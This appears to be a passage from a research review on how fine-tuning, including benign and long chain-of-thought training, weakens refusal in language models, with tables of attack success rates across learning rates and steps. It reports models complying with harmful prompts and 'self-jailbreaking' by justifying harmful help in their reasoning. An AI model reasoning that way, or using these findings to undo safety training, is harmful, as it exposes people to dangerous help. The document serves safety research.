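Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training pulls a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. In their account, performance on the alignment data falls quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model is close to its pretraining behaviour.

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Predicting a text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent, so worse compression of the alignment data means that the model has lost some of its alignment. They consider a model trained on a huge pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set and a very small new set. As the new set grows, compression of both older sets gets worse, but at very different rates:

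$$\frac{dC_{\text{align}}}{dl}\;\propto\;k\,\frac{dC_{\text{pre}}}{dl},\qquad k=\frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}$$

C is the normalised compression rate, which is higher when compression is worse, and l is the size of the new set divided by the size of the alignment set. With a hypothetical 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 billion of alignment, k is 1,000, and alignment deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast as pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

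This offers a reason why a little benign data can weaken refusal so much while barely affecting general ability. It is less useful for predicting the shape of the decline. The theorem compares how fast the two kinds of knowledge deteriorate while the new dataset is still tiny, and the claim that the decline later slows rests on the paper's experiments. The theorem also measures training only by the amount of data, so it does not include the learning rate or distinguish one epoch from five.

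Ji and colleagues found that larger models have stronger elasticity, which suggests their safety training is easier to undo, but Peng and colleagues found that larger models also have wider safety basins, which suggests it is more robust. Both findings can be true, since a larger model might tolerate random shifts in its weights better and still return to its pretraining behaviour faster when further training pushes it that way.

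A rapid early fall can be consistent with the fourth-power law, because the law describes the very beginning of training, while elasticity concerns a longer stretch that ends near the pretrained model. The decline could start slowly, speed up and then level off. None of these accounts explains why harmful answers became less common late in some longer runs.

### Slow then fast at a low learning rate

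Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, provide the most detailed measurements. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca. They trained for ten epochs (6,250 steps) with a batch size of 8 and saved a checkpoint every 150 steps. They chose a low learning rate, 5e-6, to make the curves smoother.

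At each checkpoint, they measured how far the weights had moved in a danger direction, which is the difference between the original model's weights and those of a separate copy trained on unsafe examples. They also scored the safety of the model's answers to harmful questions with a reward model, a model trained to rate answers. The score is an average on an open scale where higher is safer, and is not a refusal rate.

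When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on Dolly, its weights at first moved quickly in the danger direction, reaching a distance of 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell to below 1.0. The safety scores of Qwen3-8B and Llama-2 fell slowly at first and then faster on both datasets. Llama-3.1's score followed this pattern on Dolly but fell more evenly on Alpaca.

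These measurements fit a safety basin better than they fit the mechanism behind the fourth-power law. In that law, damage accelerates because movement into the sensitive directions accelerates. Here the movement slowed and the damage accelerated anyway, so the model must have become more sensitive to each further bit of movement. (A danger direction found by training on unsafe examples may differ from the sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues define, so this is not a direct test.)

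Runs on different amounts of Alpaca data give a rough measure of how steeply safety falls as the model moves along a danger direction. With 3,000 examples, Qwen3-8B ended about 8 units along one such direction with a safety score of 3.8. With 50,000 examples, it ended at about 12 units with a score of -0.3. If it started near 5.0, the loss in safety grew from 1.2 to 5.3, a factor of about 4.4, while the distance grew by a factor of 1.5. A quadratic loss would have grown by a factor of only 2.25, but a quadratic approximation is reliable only for changes much smaller than these.

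Guo and colleagues found a possible reason for growing sensitivity. After extra safety training, the curvature for refusal in most layers of their Llama model was about a hundred times lower than before. Fine-tuning the model on 100 benign examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, but raised the curvature for science questions there only 1.2-fold. With higher curvature, an update of the same size can damage refusal more. They measured curvature only before and after fine-tuning, so it is unknown when the increase occurred.

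The low learning rate probably made the slow phase visible. If such a phase lasted 3,000 steps at a constant 5e-6, the cumulative learning rate at its end would be 0.015. A LoRA run at a constant 2e-4 reaches the same total in 75 steps. This may be why Cao and colleagues, whose LoRA runs peaked at 2e-4, found that most of the final refusal loss had already occurred after 50 steps. Differences in LoRA settings make the comparison approximate, but the slow start and the apparent early collapse could be the same pattern of decline at different speeds.

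### Collapse after 100 examples

Guo and colleagues measured the ASR after separate five-epoch runs on 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 benign examples, with two seeds per setting. They tested the models on the harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues gathered, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives some of the Alpaca results.

| Model | Method | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
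| Llama-3.1-8B | full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 extra safety examples | full | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 extra safety examples | LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the ASR was already close to its level after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. But training on 100 examples for five epochs at a batch size of 20 takes 25 steps, and they first measured the ASR after the last step. Refusal may have fallen a little with every step, or held for 15 steps and then collapsed. The results therefore show that refusal loss can be very fast, but not whether it is abrupt.

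The plateau between 100 and 5,000 examples is also hard to interpret, because the models lost much of their general ability. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5e-5 lowered the ordinary Llama model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25%. The constant ASR therefore does not mean that fine-tuning had stopped affecting the model.

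With LoRA, unsafe answers increased more gradually. The ordinary Llama model gave slightly fewer of them after 100 examples than before fine-tuning, but many more after 5,000. Its MMLU score was still 65.3% at that point, so a general collapse in capability cannot explain the loss of refusal in this case. The LoRA runs used a different learning rate (2e-4) and batch size (32), which may account for part of the difference in how gradually unsafe answers increased.

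Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat regions of the training loss, also changed the timing. With this method, the ordinary Qwen model had an ASR of 32.7% after 100 examples, about half that with standard full fine-tuning, but 60.3% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that both LoRA and this method delay the early loss of refusals but offer less protection as training continues. Such a delay could make the results of a short test look reassuring and the decline look sudden in a long run.

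### Testing for a threshold

The most closely spaced checkpoints show refusal declining slowly at first and then faster. The apparent collapses come from runs with no measurements during the fall, so the results can be explained without a single update that suddenly removes refusal across the whole test set. For planning a training run, the number of steps in the slow phase matters more than the exact shape of the drop. That number depends strongly on the learning rate, so a safe number of steps from one run is of little use for a run with a different learning rate.

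A better test would save checkpoints at doubling intervals (1, 2, 4, 8 steps and onward past 32), at several learning rates and with several seeds. At each checkpoint it would record the refusal rate and, for every harmful prompt, the log-odds that the response opens with a refusal. If the log-odds fall in a straight line while refusals disappear quickly, the apparent threshold comes from how probabilities turn into answers. If the log-odds stay level and then drop sharply, the model has left something like a basin, a region of weight space where refusal barely changes.

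Researchers could use the same checkpoints to test the fourth-power law by plotting the loss in log-probability against the cumulative learning rate on log-log axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. Early in training, a slope near 4 would support Springer and colleagues, and a slope near 2 would mean that the first updates already push against refusal. A slope below 1 would mean that the loss is fastest at the start, as in the elasticity account.

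## High and low learning rates at equal task performance

A model fine-tuned at a low learning rate may keep refusing harmful requests only because it has learned very little. At a learning rate of zero, the model would not change at all. A fair test therefore compares runs that have learned the new task about equally well.

Researchers match runs either by their gain on held-out questions from the new task or by their training loss. Matching by gain is closer to what a developer wants, but the measurement is noisy when the test set is small. Training loss is easier to match exactly, but two models with the same loss can differ in how well they answer new questions. Kim and colleagues matched their runs only on MT-Bench, which does not measure what the model learned from Dolly.

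Most studies with a closer match come from research on forgetting in general, and only some of them test refusal.

### Equal gains, unequal forgetting

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks: chemistry questions, calls to software tools, and American bar exam questions. Each run lasted two epochs with AdamW and a cosine schedule. They tried learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, with three seeds per setting. In the main experiments, retention is the average score on nine categories of ability the model had before fine-tuning. Seven are general, such as coding, mathematics and following instructions. The other two are WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, a set of prompts for testing refusal.

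Their clearest matched pair comes from a separate tool-use comparison, which used six general benchmarks and no safety test.

| Test | Original model | Rate 1e-5, batch 16 | Rate 5e-5, batch 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (new task) | 41.24% | 66.32% | 67.35% |
| Instruction following | 73.26% | 69.86% | 40.05% |
| Coding | 64.02% | 61.18% | 47.36% |
| General knowledge | 71.76% | 71.57% | 70.48% |
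| Average of all six older abilities | 64.97% | 63.54% | 54.26% |

With the lower learning rate and smaller batch, tool-use accuracy was 1.03 percentage points lower, but the model kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question, which is less than the spread between seeds. A developer who chose the run with the best task accuracy would have picked the one that lost far more of the older abilities.

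The contrast was even larger when Joshi and colleagues repeated a published comparison on two Llama models. The new task was either MMLU or IFEval, which tests instruction following. Retention was the average score on five other tests, including WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

| Model and new task | Rate and batch size | Task gain | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 1e-5, 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
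| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 5e-5, 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 5e-6, 32 | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 5e-5, 128 | +22.56 | −25.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 2e-5, 16 | +6.23 | −2.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 1e-4, 128 | +4.32 | −24.00 |

On MMLU, the lower learning rate was better for both the new task and the old ones. On IFEval, the high rate gained 4 more points on the new task than the lower rate did, but lost 24 more on the old ones.

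Cumulative learning rate predicts the wrong order of refusal loss for the MMLU runs. The 8B run at 5e-5 had five times the learning rate of the run at 1e-5, but its larger batch gave it only an eighth as many updates. Its cumulative learning rate was therefore about five eighths of the other run's, yet its refusal rate fell 33 points while the other's did not fall. Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs showed the same pattern for harmful answers.

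### The refusal and jailbreak scores

An average over nine categories can hide a loss in one of them. For the main experiments, Joshi and colleagues also give scores for each category at the settings with the best balance of task gain and retention. All runs below used a batch size of 16.

| Model | New task and rate | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 21.54 | 77.22 | 61.88 |
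| Qwen2.5-7B | chemistry, 3e-5 | 17.98 | 75.13 | 60.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | tool use, 2e-5 | 17.63 | 73.76 | 59.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | law, 5e-5 | 10.68 | 65.22 | 51.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 32.81 | 79.83 | 66.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | chemistry, 3e-5 | 24.90 | 77.86 | 64.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | tool use, 2e-5 | 26.59 | 78.18 | 64.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | law, 4e-5 | 15.16 | 73.45 | 60.82 |

A judge model labels each answer, and the score is its agreement with the labels in the dataset. The dataset also contains harmless prompts, so the scores are not pure refusal rates. Higher is better on both tests.

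Even these well-chosen settings weakened resistance to jailbreaks, which a small drop in the average score can hide. After chemistry training, the 14B model lost only 1.3 points on average but 7.9 on WildJailbreak, about a quarter of its original score. Law training roughly halved both models' WildJailbreak scores. WildGuardTest scores held up much better, except in the 7B law run, where they fell by 12 points.

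The table has no high-rate runs to compare with, so it doesn't show how much safety the lower rates preserved at equal task gain. The best evidence comes from the five categories in which the model writes a free answer, which include both safety tests. At 1e-4, their average fell by about 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method. The four categories with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8 points.

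Guo and colleagues give another reason not to infer refusal from general ability. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, their models were somewhat worse at answering science questions and recalling news articles, but these losses were much smaller than the rise in attack success rate (ASR). Joshi and colleagues found that most of their nine categories rose and fell together across settings. A large loss of general ability therefore suggests that refusal has weakened too, but good general scores are weak evidence that it has survived.

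### Where severe forgetting begins

Joshi and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic when average retention drops by more than 12 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the learning rate at which this happened depended on the task. The drop stayed under 12 points in the chemistry run at 3e-5 (1.4 points), the tool-use run at 2e-5 (2.8) and the law run at 5e-5 (9.9). At 1e-4, the losses in the two groups of tests work out to an overall drop of about 12 points or more on every task, so the threshold for law lies between 5e-5 and 1e-4.

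On chemistry and tool use, some learning rates past the threshold still gave task accuracy within 3 points of the best, so a developer looking only at task accuracy would not have known to avoid them.

A third epoch at the low rate improved chemistry accuracy slightly and barely changed retention, but the result still trailed two epochs at a higher rate. One extra epoch is a weak test, though. If a rate of 1e-5 needs five times as many steps as 5e-5 to reach the same point, matching two epochs at the higher rate would take ten at the lower one. Training for fewer epochs at a high rate would not prevent severe forgetting, which began early in training.

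Below the threshold, a batch size of 16 usually matched or beat larger batches on the new task without hurting retention. This is in some tension with earlier advice, because Kim and colleagues and Qi and colleagues had generally found that models fine-tuned with larger batches gave fewer harmful answers.

The studies conflict partly because they held different things equal. With a fixed number of epochs, a large batch may look safer only because the model gets fewer updates and learns less. The studies also measured different outcomes. Safety makes up two ninths of Joshi and colleagues' average, so a modest loss of refusal could go unnoticed. Their result supports using small batches at low learning rates to preserve general ability. The evidence on refusal still favours larger batches, but nobody has compared batch sizes on harmful prompts at equal task gain.

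### Equal training loss

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared runs at equal training loss. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, on the preferred answers from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They measured only general ability, using six multiple-choice tests. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates scored lower. The learning rate schedule doesn't explain this difference, because the rate stayed constant after a short warm-up.

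To explain this, they measured how far fine-tuning rotates a model's internal representations, using the average angle between the main directions of variation in a layer's activations before and after training. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles, and most of the difference arose in the first training steps.

They then looked along individual updates during the first 100 steps. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the size of the update, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly, because a longer step gets less benefit from its last part than from its first. In the simplest case, the loss along an update of size α is a quadratic curve, and

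$$\frac{\text{drift}}{\text{loss reduction}}=\frac{c\,\alpha}{g\,\alpha-\tfrac12 h\,\alpha^2}=\frac{c}{g-\tfrac12 h\,\alpha}$$

where c is the drift per unit of step, g is the initial slope of the loss and h is its curvature. If all three equal 1, a step of 0.1 causes 1.05 units of drift for each unit of loss reduction, and a step of 0.8 causes 1.67. A run made of large steps therefore drifts further on its way to the same loss.

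Curvature enters the formula in the same way as step size. Consistent with this, Rofin and colleagues found that models forget more when pretraining leaves them in a more sharply curved region. They also found that curvature tends to rise as developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, so two models of the same size could tolerate different fine-tuning rates because of how their pretraining ended. The causal link is unproven. In a short pretraining run meant to test it, lowering the rate did not raise the curvature.

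The formula also implies that lowering the rate helps less and less, because the ratio approaches a minimum of c/g as α shrinks. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using models with 6 million parameters. They trained the models on English, then on Spanish until all had reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates preserved more English, but below a certain rate there was no further benefit, and halving the rate only doubled the number of steps. Mixing text like the original training data into the fine-tuning data removed most of the forgetting, even at high rates.

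Neither study tested refusal. Rofin and colleagues started from models without safety training, which had no trained refusal to lose. Their mechanism could apply to refusal, since refusal also depends on internal representations, but that is an extrapolation.

### What a small rate can cost

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a small learning rate when adapting a model to a specialised field. Lin and colleagues did not measure safety, but they found that a small learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general ability while keeping comparable performance in the new field. It does not remove the loss in every case, and neither did any other method they tried, so they also propose TALR, which gives less weight to tokens that the model assigns low probability.

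In some cases, a lower learning rate preserves more of a model's earlier performance without reducing its gain on the new task. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026, *Self-Preservation in Language Models*) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 64 updates on 1,024 examples of judging the stance of a text. At a rate of 1e-7, accuracy on the new task rose by 12.0 points, and the model kept 97% of its previously correct answers on four other tests. At 3e-6, accuracy rose by 9.7 points and the model kept 82%. At 1e-5, accuracy fell and the model kept only 33%. The gains did not follow a smooth trend across rates, and the experiment used only two seeds, so the ranking of the lower rates is uncertain.

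In another run by Cho and colleagues, accuracy barely changed because 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Similarly, the refusal rate could stay stable while the model stops refusing some prompts and starts refusing others.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, object that a small fixed learning rate can sacrifice much of the performance on the new task. They used three tasks that their models did badly at: facts about invented authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician. The table gives the score on the new task, followed by the average change in points on four tests of general ability. For Galician, the task score is the share of comparisons in which a judge rated the fine-tuned model's language at least as good as the original model's, adjusted for ties.

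| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Small fixed rate | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 83.5% (−9.6) | 65.8% (−1.5) | 83.3% (+0.1) |
| Llama-3-8B, new facts | 83.3% (−9.0) | 69.5% (−1.4) | 84.3% (−1.2) |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5% (−10.9) | 56.7% (+0.6) | 65.0% (−1.6) |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8% (−9.6) | 51.7% (−0.1) | 56.7% (+1.7) |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0% (−14.3) | 77.5% (−0.7) | 90.0% (−2.4) |
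| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0% (−8.5) | 94.0% (−1.8) | 98.5% (−0.5) |

Qwen3-4B answered 53.5% of the questions about invented authors correctly before training, so the small learning rate achieved only about 40% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison puts small rates at a slight disadvantage because Prashant and colleagues picked the largest rate that lowered general ability by less than 2 points, and trained for at most five epochs. A slightly higher rate or a longer run might have recovered much of the difference. On the same kind of chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues' balanced setting reached 34.6 points, compared with 36.8 for the run with the highest task score.

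Improving task performance without losing retention seems harder when the model must learn new facts. In Joshi and colleagues' law task, which partly tests recall because many test questions reword training questions, the balanced setting gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 points of retention. Among runs that lost no more than 3 points of retention, the largest gain was 7.3 points. A low rate probably reduces task gains only a little when the model mostly has to learn a format or make better use of what it knows, and more when it has to memorise.

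### A rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues' alternative, called FINCH, divides a base rate ρ by the square root of the recent training loss:

$$\eta_i=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{m_i+\varepsilon}}$$

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, m_i is a running average of the loss on recent batches, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rate is capped at 5e-5. If the loss falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.25, the rate rises from ρ/2 to ρ and then to 2ρ, unless it reaches the cap. An ordinary cosine schedule instead lowers the rate after its warm-up.

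The rule comes from a bound on how much one update can damage older behaviour. In plain gradient descent, the change in the log-probability of any earlier answer is at most about proportional to the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient in turn depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the target answers, and a standard inequality limits that gap to a multiple of the square root of the loss. For small learning rates, the damage per step is therefore at most about

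$$C\,\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal L_i}$$

for some constant C. Dividing the rate by the square root of the loss keeps this limit the same at every step.

The bound covers every possible prompt and answer, so in principle it includes refusals. It can't be used to estimate how much refusal is lost, because C is unknown and the actual damage may be far below the limit. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, where the size of the update depends much less on the size of the gradient.

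Prashant and colleagues tested general ability, truthfulness and calibration, but not refusal. FINCH is still a good candidate for a refusal experiment because it keeps the learning rate lowest during the first 50 steps, when Cao and colleagues found that most refusal loss occurred.

### Is weight distance the real dose?

Kim and colleagues found a positive correlation between ASR and how far the weights had moved, though they give no coefficient. This is some evidence that refusal loss depends only on that distance. If it does, a developer could track the distance and stop at a fixed limit, whatever the learning rate. However, the learning rate could produce the correlation by itself, since raising it tends to increase both distance and ASR.

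Their own attempt to limit weight changes with an L2 regularisation penalty had little effect on the ASR, which fell from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and stayed at 18.46% on Alpaca. MT-Bench scores fell in both cases. Prashant and colleagues had mixed results with a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their original values. It nearly halved Qwen3-4B's loss of general ability when the model learned new facts, but increased the loss on Galician from 14.3 to 18.6 points.

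Joshi and colleagues looked for signs during training that would warn of severe forgetting. They tracked the sum of all weight changes, the straight-line distance the weights moved and the largest single change, each in absolute terms and relative to the original weights. Neither these measures nor the training loss differed noticeably between runs with severe forgetting and the other runs.

The two findings can both be true, because distance may rise with the ASR across a wide range of settings but fail to distinguish two runs that learned the same task equally well. The outcomes also differed, since Kim and colleagues scored harmful answers and Joshi and colleagues mostly measured general ability. No one has reported whether distance predicts refusal among runs with equal task gain.

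There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Training weakens refusal over much shorter distances than random noise does, and in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' runs at low learning rates, even distance in the danger direction did not consistently predict refusal loss.

Measures of what the model computes may work better than measures of its weights. The angles in Rofin and colleagues' experiments distinguished high learning rates from low ones at equal training loss, and Sabbaghi and colleagues found that safety declined as the model's output probabilities moved away from the original. But either measure would reveal little about refusal unless it used harmful prompts, and a developer who already runs harmful prompts through each checkpoint can count the refusals directly.

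## Refusal during long chain-of-thought fine-tuning

Long chain-of-thought fine-tuning trains a model on answers that contain long written reasoning, usually from a stronger model. Developers use it to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Long answers are harder to learn than short ones, and a model may need several epochs before its reasoning improves outside the subject of the training data. Any refusal loss in the first epoch may therefore come before much of the improvement in reasoning.

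### Before and after reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three openly available reasoning models with Qwen-32B-instruct, the chat model they describe as the starting point for all three. Their harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts that drew an answer a moderation model classed as harmful. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

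| Model | Harmful score | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.70 | 40.40% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.50 | 49.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.70 | 55.56% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.40 | 58.59% |

The models that gained more in reasoning also gave more harmful answers. This is weak evidence that better reasoning itself causes the harm, because there were only three models and they were trained on different data. Huang and colleagues downloaded the finished models, so they had no control over learning rates or epochs, and they measured the total change but not when it happened during training.

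They also measured how restoring refusal affects reasoning. Training s1.1-32B for five epochs at a learning rate of 5e-5 on 1,000 harmful questions with direct refusals cut its harmful score from 60.40 to 0.80. Its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.40% to 32.49%, below the original chat model's 40.76%. Training on safety examples with long reasoning kept accuracy at 56.31% but left a harmful score of 30.80. They tried only one learning rate and one number of epochs, so a lower learning rate or fewer epochs might have balanced safety and accuracy better.

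Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found even larger increases. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, the ASR was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models made from them. They used a low threshold for harm, 2 out of 5, so these rates can't be compared with those from judges that count only full harmful help. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One series, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, so severe refusal loss does not require a large dataset.

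In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model justified helping in its chain of thought, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, it might assume that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. The models could still identify harmful requests, since they labelled 95% to 99% of the same prompts as unsafe when asked directly.

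### Reasoning falls, then recovers

Ren and colleagues tracked both reasoning and safety during training. They trained Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B with their default settings of eight epochs (640 steps) and a peak learning rate of 5e-5. The default run used 20,480 examples of mathematics problems with reasoning and solutions written by Qwen3-32B, including only solutions whose final answers passed an automatic check.

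The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B over three seeds. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Step | Epochs | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 39.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% |
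| 80 | 1 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Programming accuracy fell by more than half in the first 20 steps. Because the learning rate was still warming up, those steps contributed only about 1% of the run's cumulative learning rate. Programming and science had roughly recovered by step 40, while instruction following (IFEval) took two to four epochs.

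Much of the early drop probably comes from unfinished answers. The average response to a science question grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 by step 20, against a limit of 32,768, then shrank to 9,000 by the end of training. Early on, the model had learned to reason at length but kept following unproductive paths, and it sometimes reached the limit before giving an answer.

Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern. In science, InternLM2.5-20B fell from 20.9% before training to 8.1% at step 40, then rose to 41.4% by the end, but its instruction following finished below its starting level. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, gained little or nothing on most tests even after eight epochs.

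A lower learning rate prolonged the poor phase. After one epoch at 5e-5, Qwen3-14B scored 54.3% on instruction following. At 1e-5, it scored 40.5% after one epoch and 41.6% in a separate two-epoch run, where its science answers still averaged over 19,000 tokens. Low rates usually protect refusal in ordinary fine-tuning, but Ren and colleagues report no safety results for these runs, so it is unknown whether the lower rate protected refusal here.

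### When harmful answers become more common

Ren and colleagues measured safety with HEx-PHI, a 300-prompt version of the set Qi and colleagues gathered. GPT-4.1 graded the final answers, and only a harmfulness score of 5 counted as a successful attack. Qwen3-14B's attack success rate rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% after eight epochs. The rate also rose substantially for the other two models.

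Most of this increase probably came early. The ASR averaged 44.8% over the run's checkpoints, which were at steps 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. The average would have been just over 31% if the ASR had risen linearly with the number of steps, and about 34% if the rise had been proportional to the cumulative learning rate.

The average also puts a rough minimum on the increase during the first epoch. Suppose the ASR never fell between checkpoints. The four checkpoints after the first epoch then averaged at most 53.7%, so the first four averaged at least

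$$\frac{8\times 44.8-4\times 53.7}{4}\approx 35.9$$

If the ASR never rose above 53.7%, it must have been at least 35.9% by step 80, the end of the first epoch. On that assumption, the first epoch accounts for at least 16 of the 34 points, and the other seven epochs together account for at most 18. The increase therefore slowed sharply after the first epoch, though the average does not show whether the ASR leveled off or kept rising slowly.

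Reasoning outside mathematics improved later than mathematical reasoning. By the end of the first epoch, Qwen3-14B had made about two thirds of its eventual gain on competition mathematics, but only a quarter of its gain in programming and a fifth of its gain in science. Further training reversed the early losses in those abilities but did not bring the ASR back down to its starting level.

Safety scores are least reliable at the checkpoints around step 20. A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning never gives a final answer, and a judge given only final answers may score it as harmless. Ren and colleagues report variation between seeds for reasoning and general ability, but not for safety. Even so, sampling error on 300 prompts is about 3 points at most, so an increase of 34 points is very unlikely to be noise.

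They also searched the model's reasoning for phrases that justify a harmful answer, such as "for educational purposes". The share of responses with several such phrases rose from 6.3% to 67.3%, and its correlation with the ASR across checkpoints was 0.979. Two measures that both rise during training will usually correlate strongly, so this correlation is only modest evidence that the justifications cause the harmful answers.

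### What a pretrained starting point changes

All three models were pretrained without instruction tuning or separate safety training. They often gave short refusals anyway, perhaps because they had seen refusals in their pretraining text. The ASR curve therefore shows how quickly reasoning training makes a pretrained model comply with harmful requests. Refusal learned through dedicated safety training might last longer or disappear just as quickly.

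A pretrained model may also get a low harmfulness score because it answers badly. Learning to write complete, organised answers could raise the ASR without making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A control experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that better writing alone does not cause most of the increase in ASR. They removed the long reasoning from the training examples and kept the same questions, final solutions and training settings. The resulting model wrote better answers to ordinary requests than the one trained with reasoning, scoring 2.11 against 1.42 from a reward model, but its ASR was only 23.3%.

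The control also shows that refusal loss depends on more than the number of steps and the learning rate. Both runs had 640 steps at the same learning rates, but the ASR rose by 33.7 points with long reasoning and by 3.3 points without it. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to habits the model learns from long reasoning, such as looking for a way around each obstacle. But the longer examples also gave the model many more tokens to learn from at each step, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its length.

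### Repetition and fresh data at 640 steps

Ren and colleagues compared training on repeated examples with training on fresh ones and showed which produces better reasoning. All three runs below trained Qwen3-14B for 640 steps.

| Examples | Passes | Batch size | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| about 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
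| about 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

At the same batch size, training for eight epochs on a small set gave a score 13.7 points higher on competition mathematics than training for one epoch on a set eight times as large. The difference is far larger than the standard deviation between seeds in the default run, which was 1.7 points. When fine-tuning on long reasoning, repeating examples seems to help the model learn the method.

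The default run did better still. Ren and colleagues credit its more varied data, but it also used a batch size of 256, so each update included eight times as many examples. The comparison does not separate the effects of data variety and batch size.

Neither small-batch run has reported HEx-PHI results, so the effect of repetition on refusal is unknown. If refusal loss depends only on the number of updates and their learning rates, the two runs should have the same ASR. If it grows as the model adopts long reasoning, the run with repeated examples should have a higher ASR, because repetition taught the model to reason better.

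### Higher and constant rates

The same group also trained Qwen3-14B for 16 epochs under harsher schedules. The table gives the accuracy at the end of each run, with the default schedule for comparison. The cumulative learning rates include the warm-up.

| Peak rate and schedule | Epochs | Cumulative learning rate | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-5, cosine | 8 | 0.016 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
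| 5e-5, cosine | 16 | 0.032 | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| 5e-5, constant | 16 | 0.061 | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 1e-4, constant | 16 | 0.122 | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

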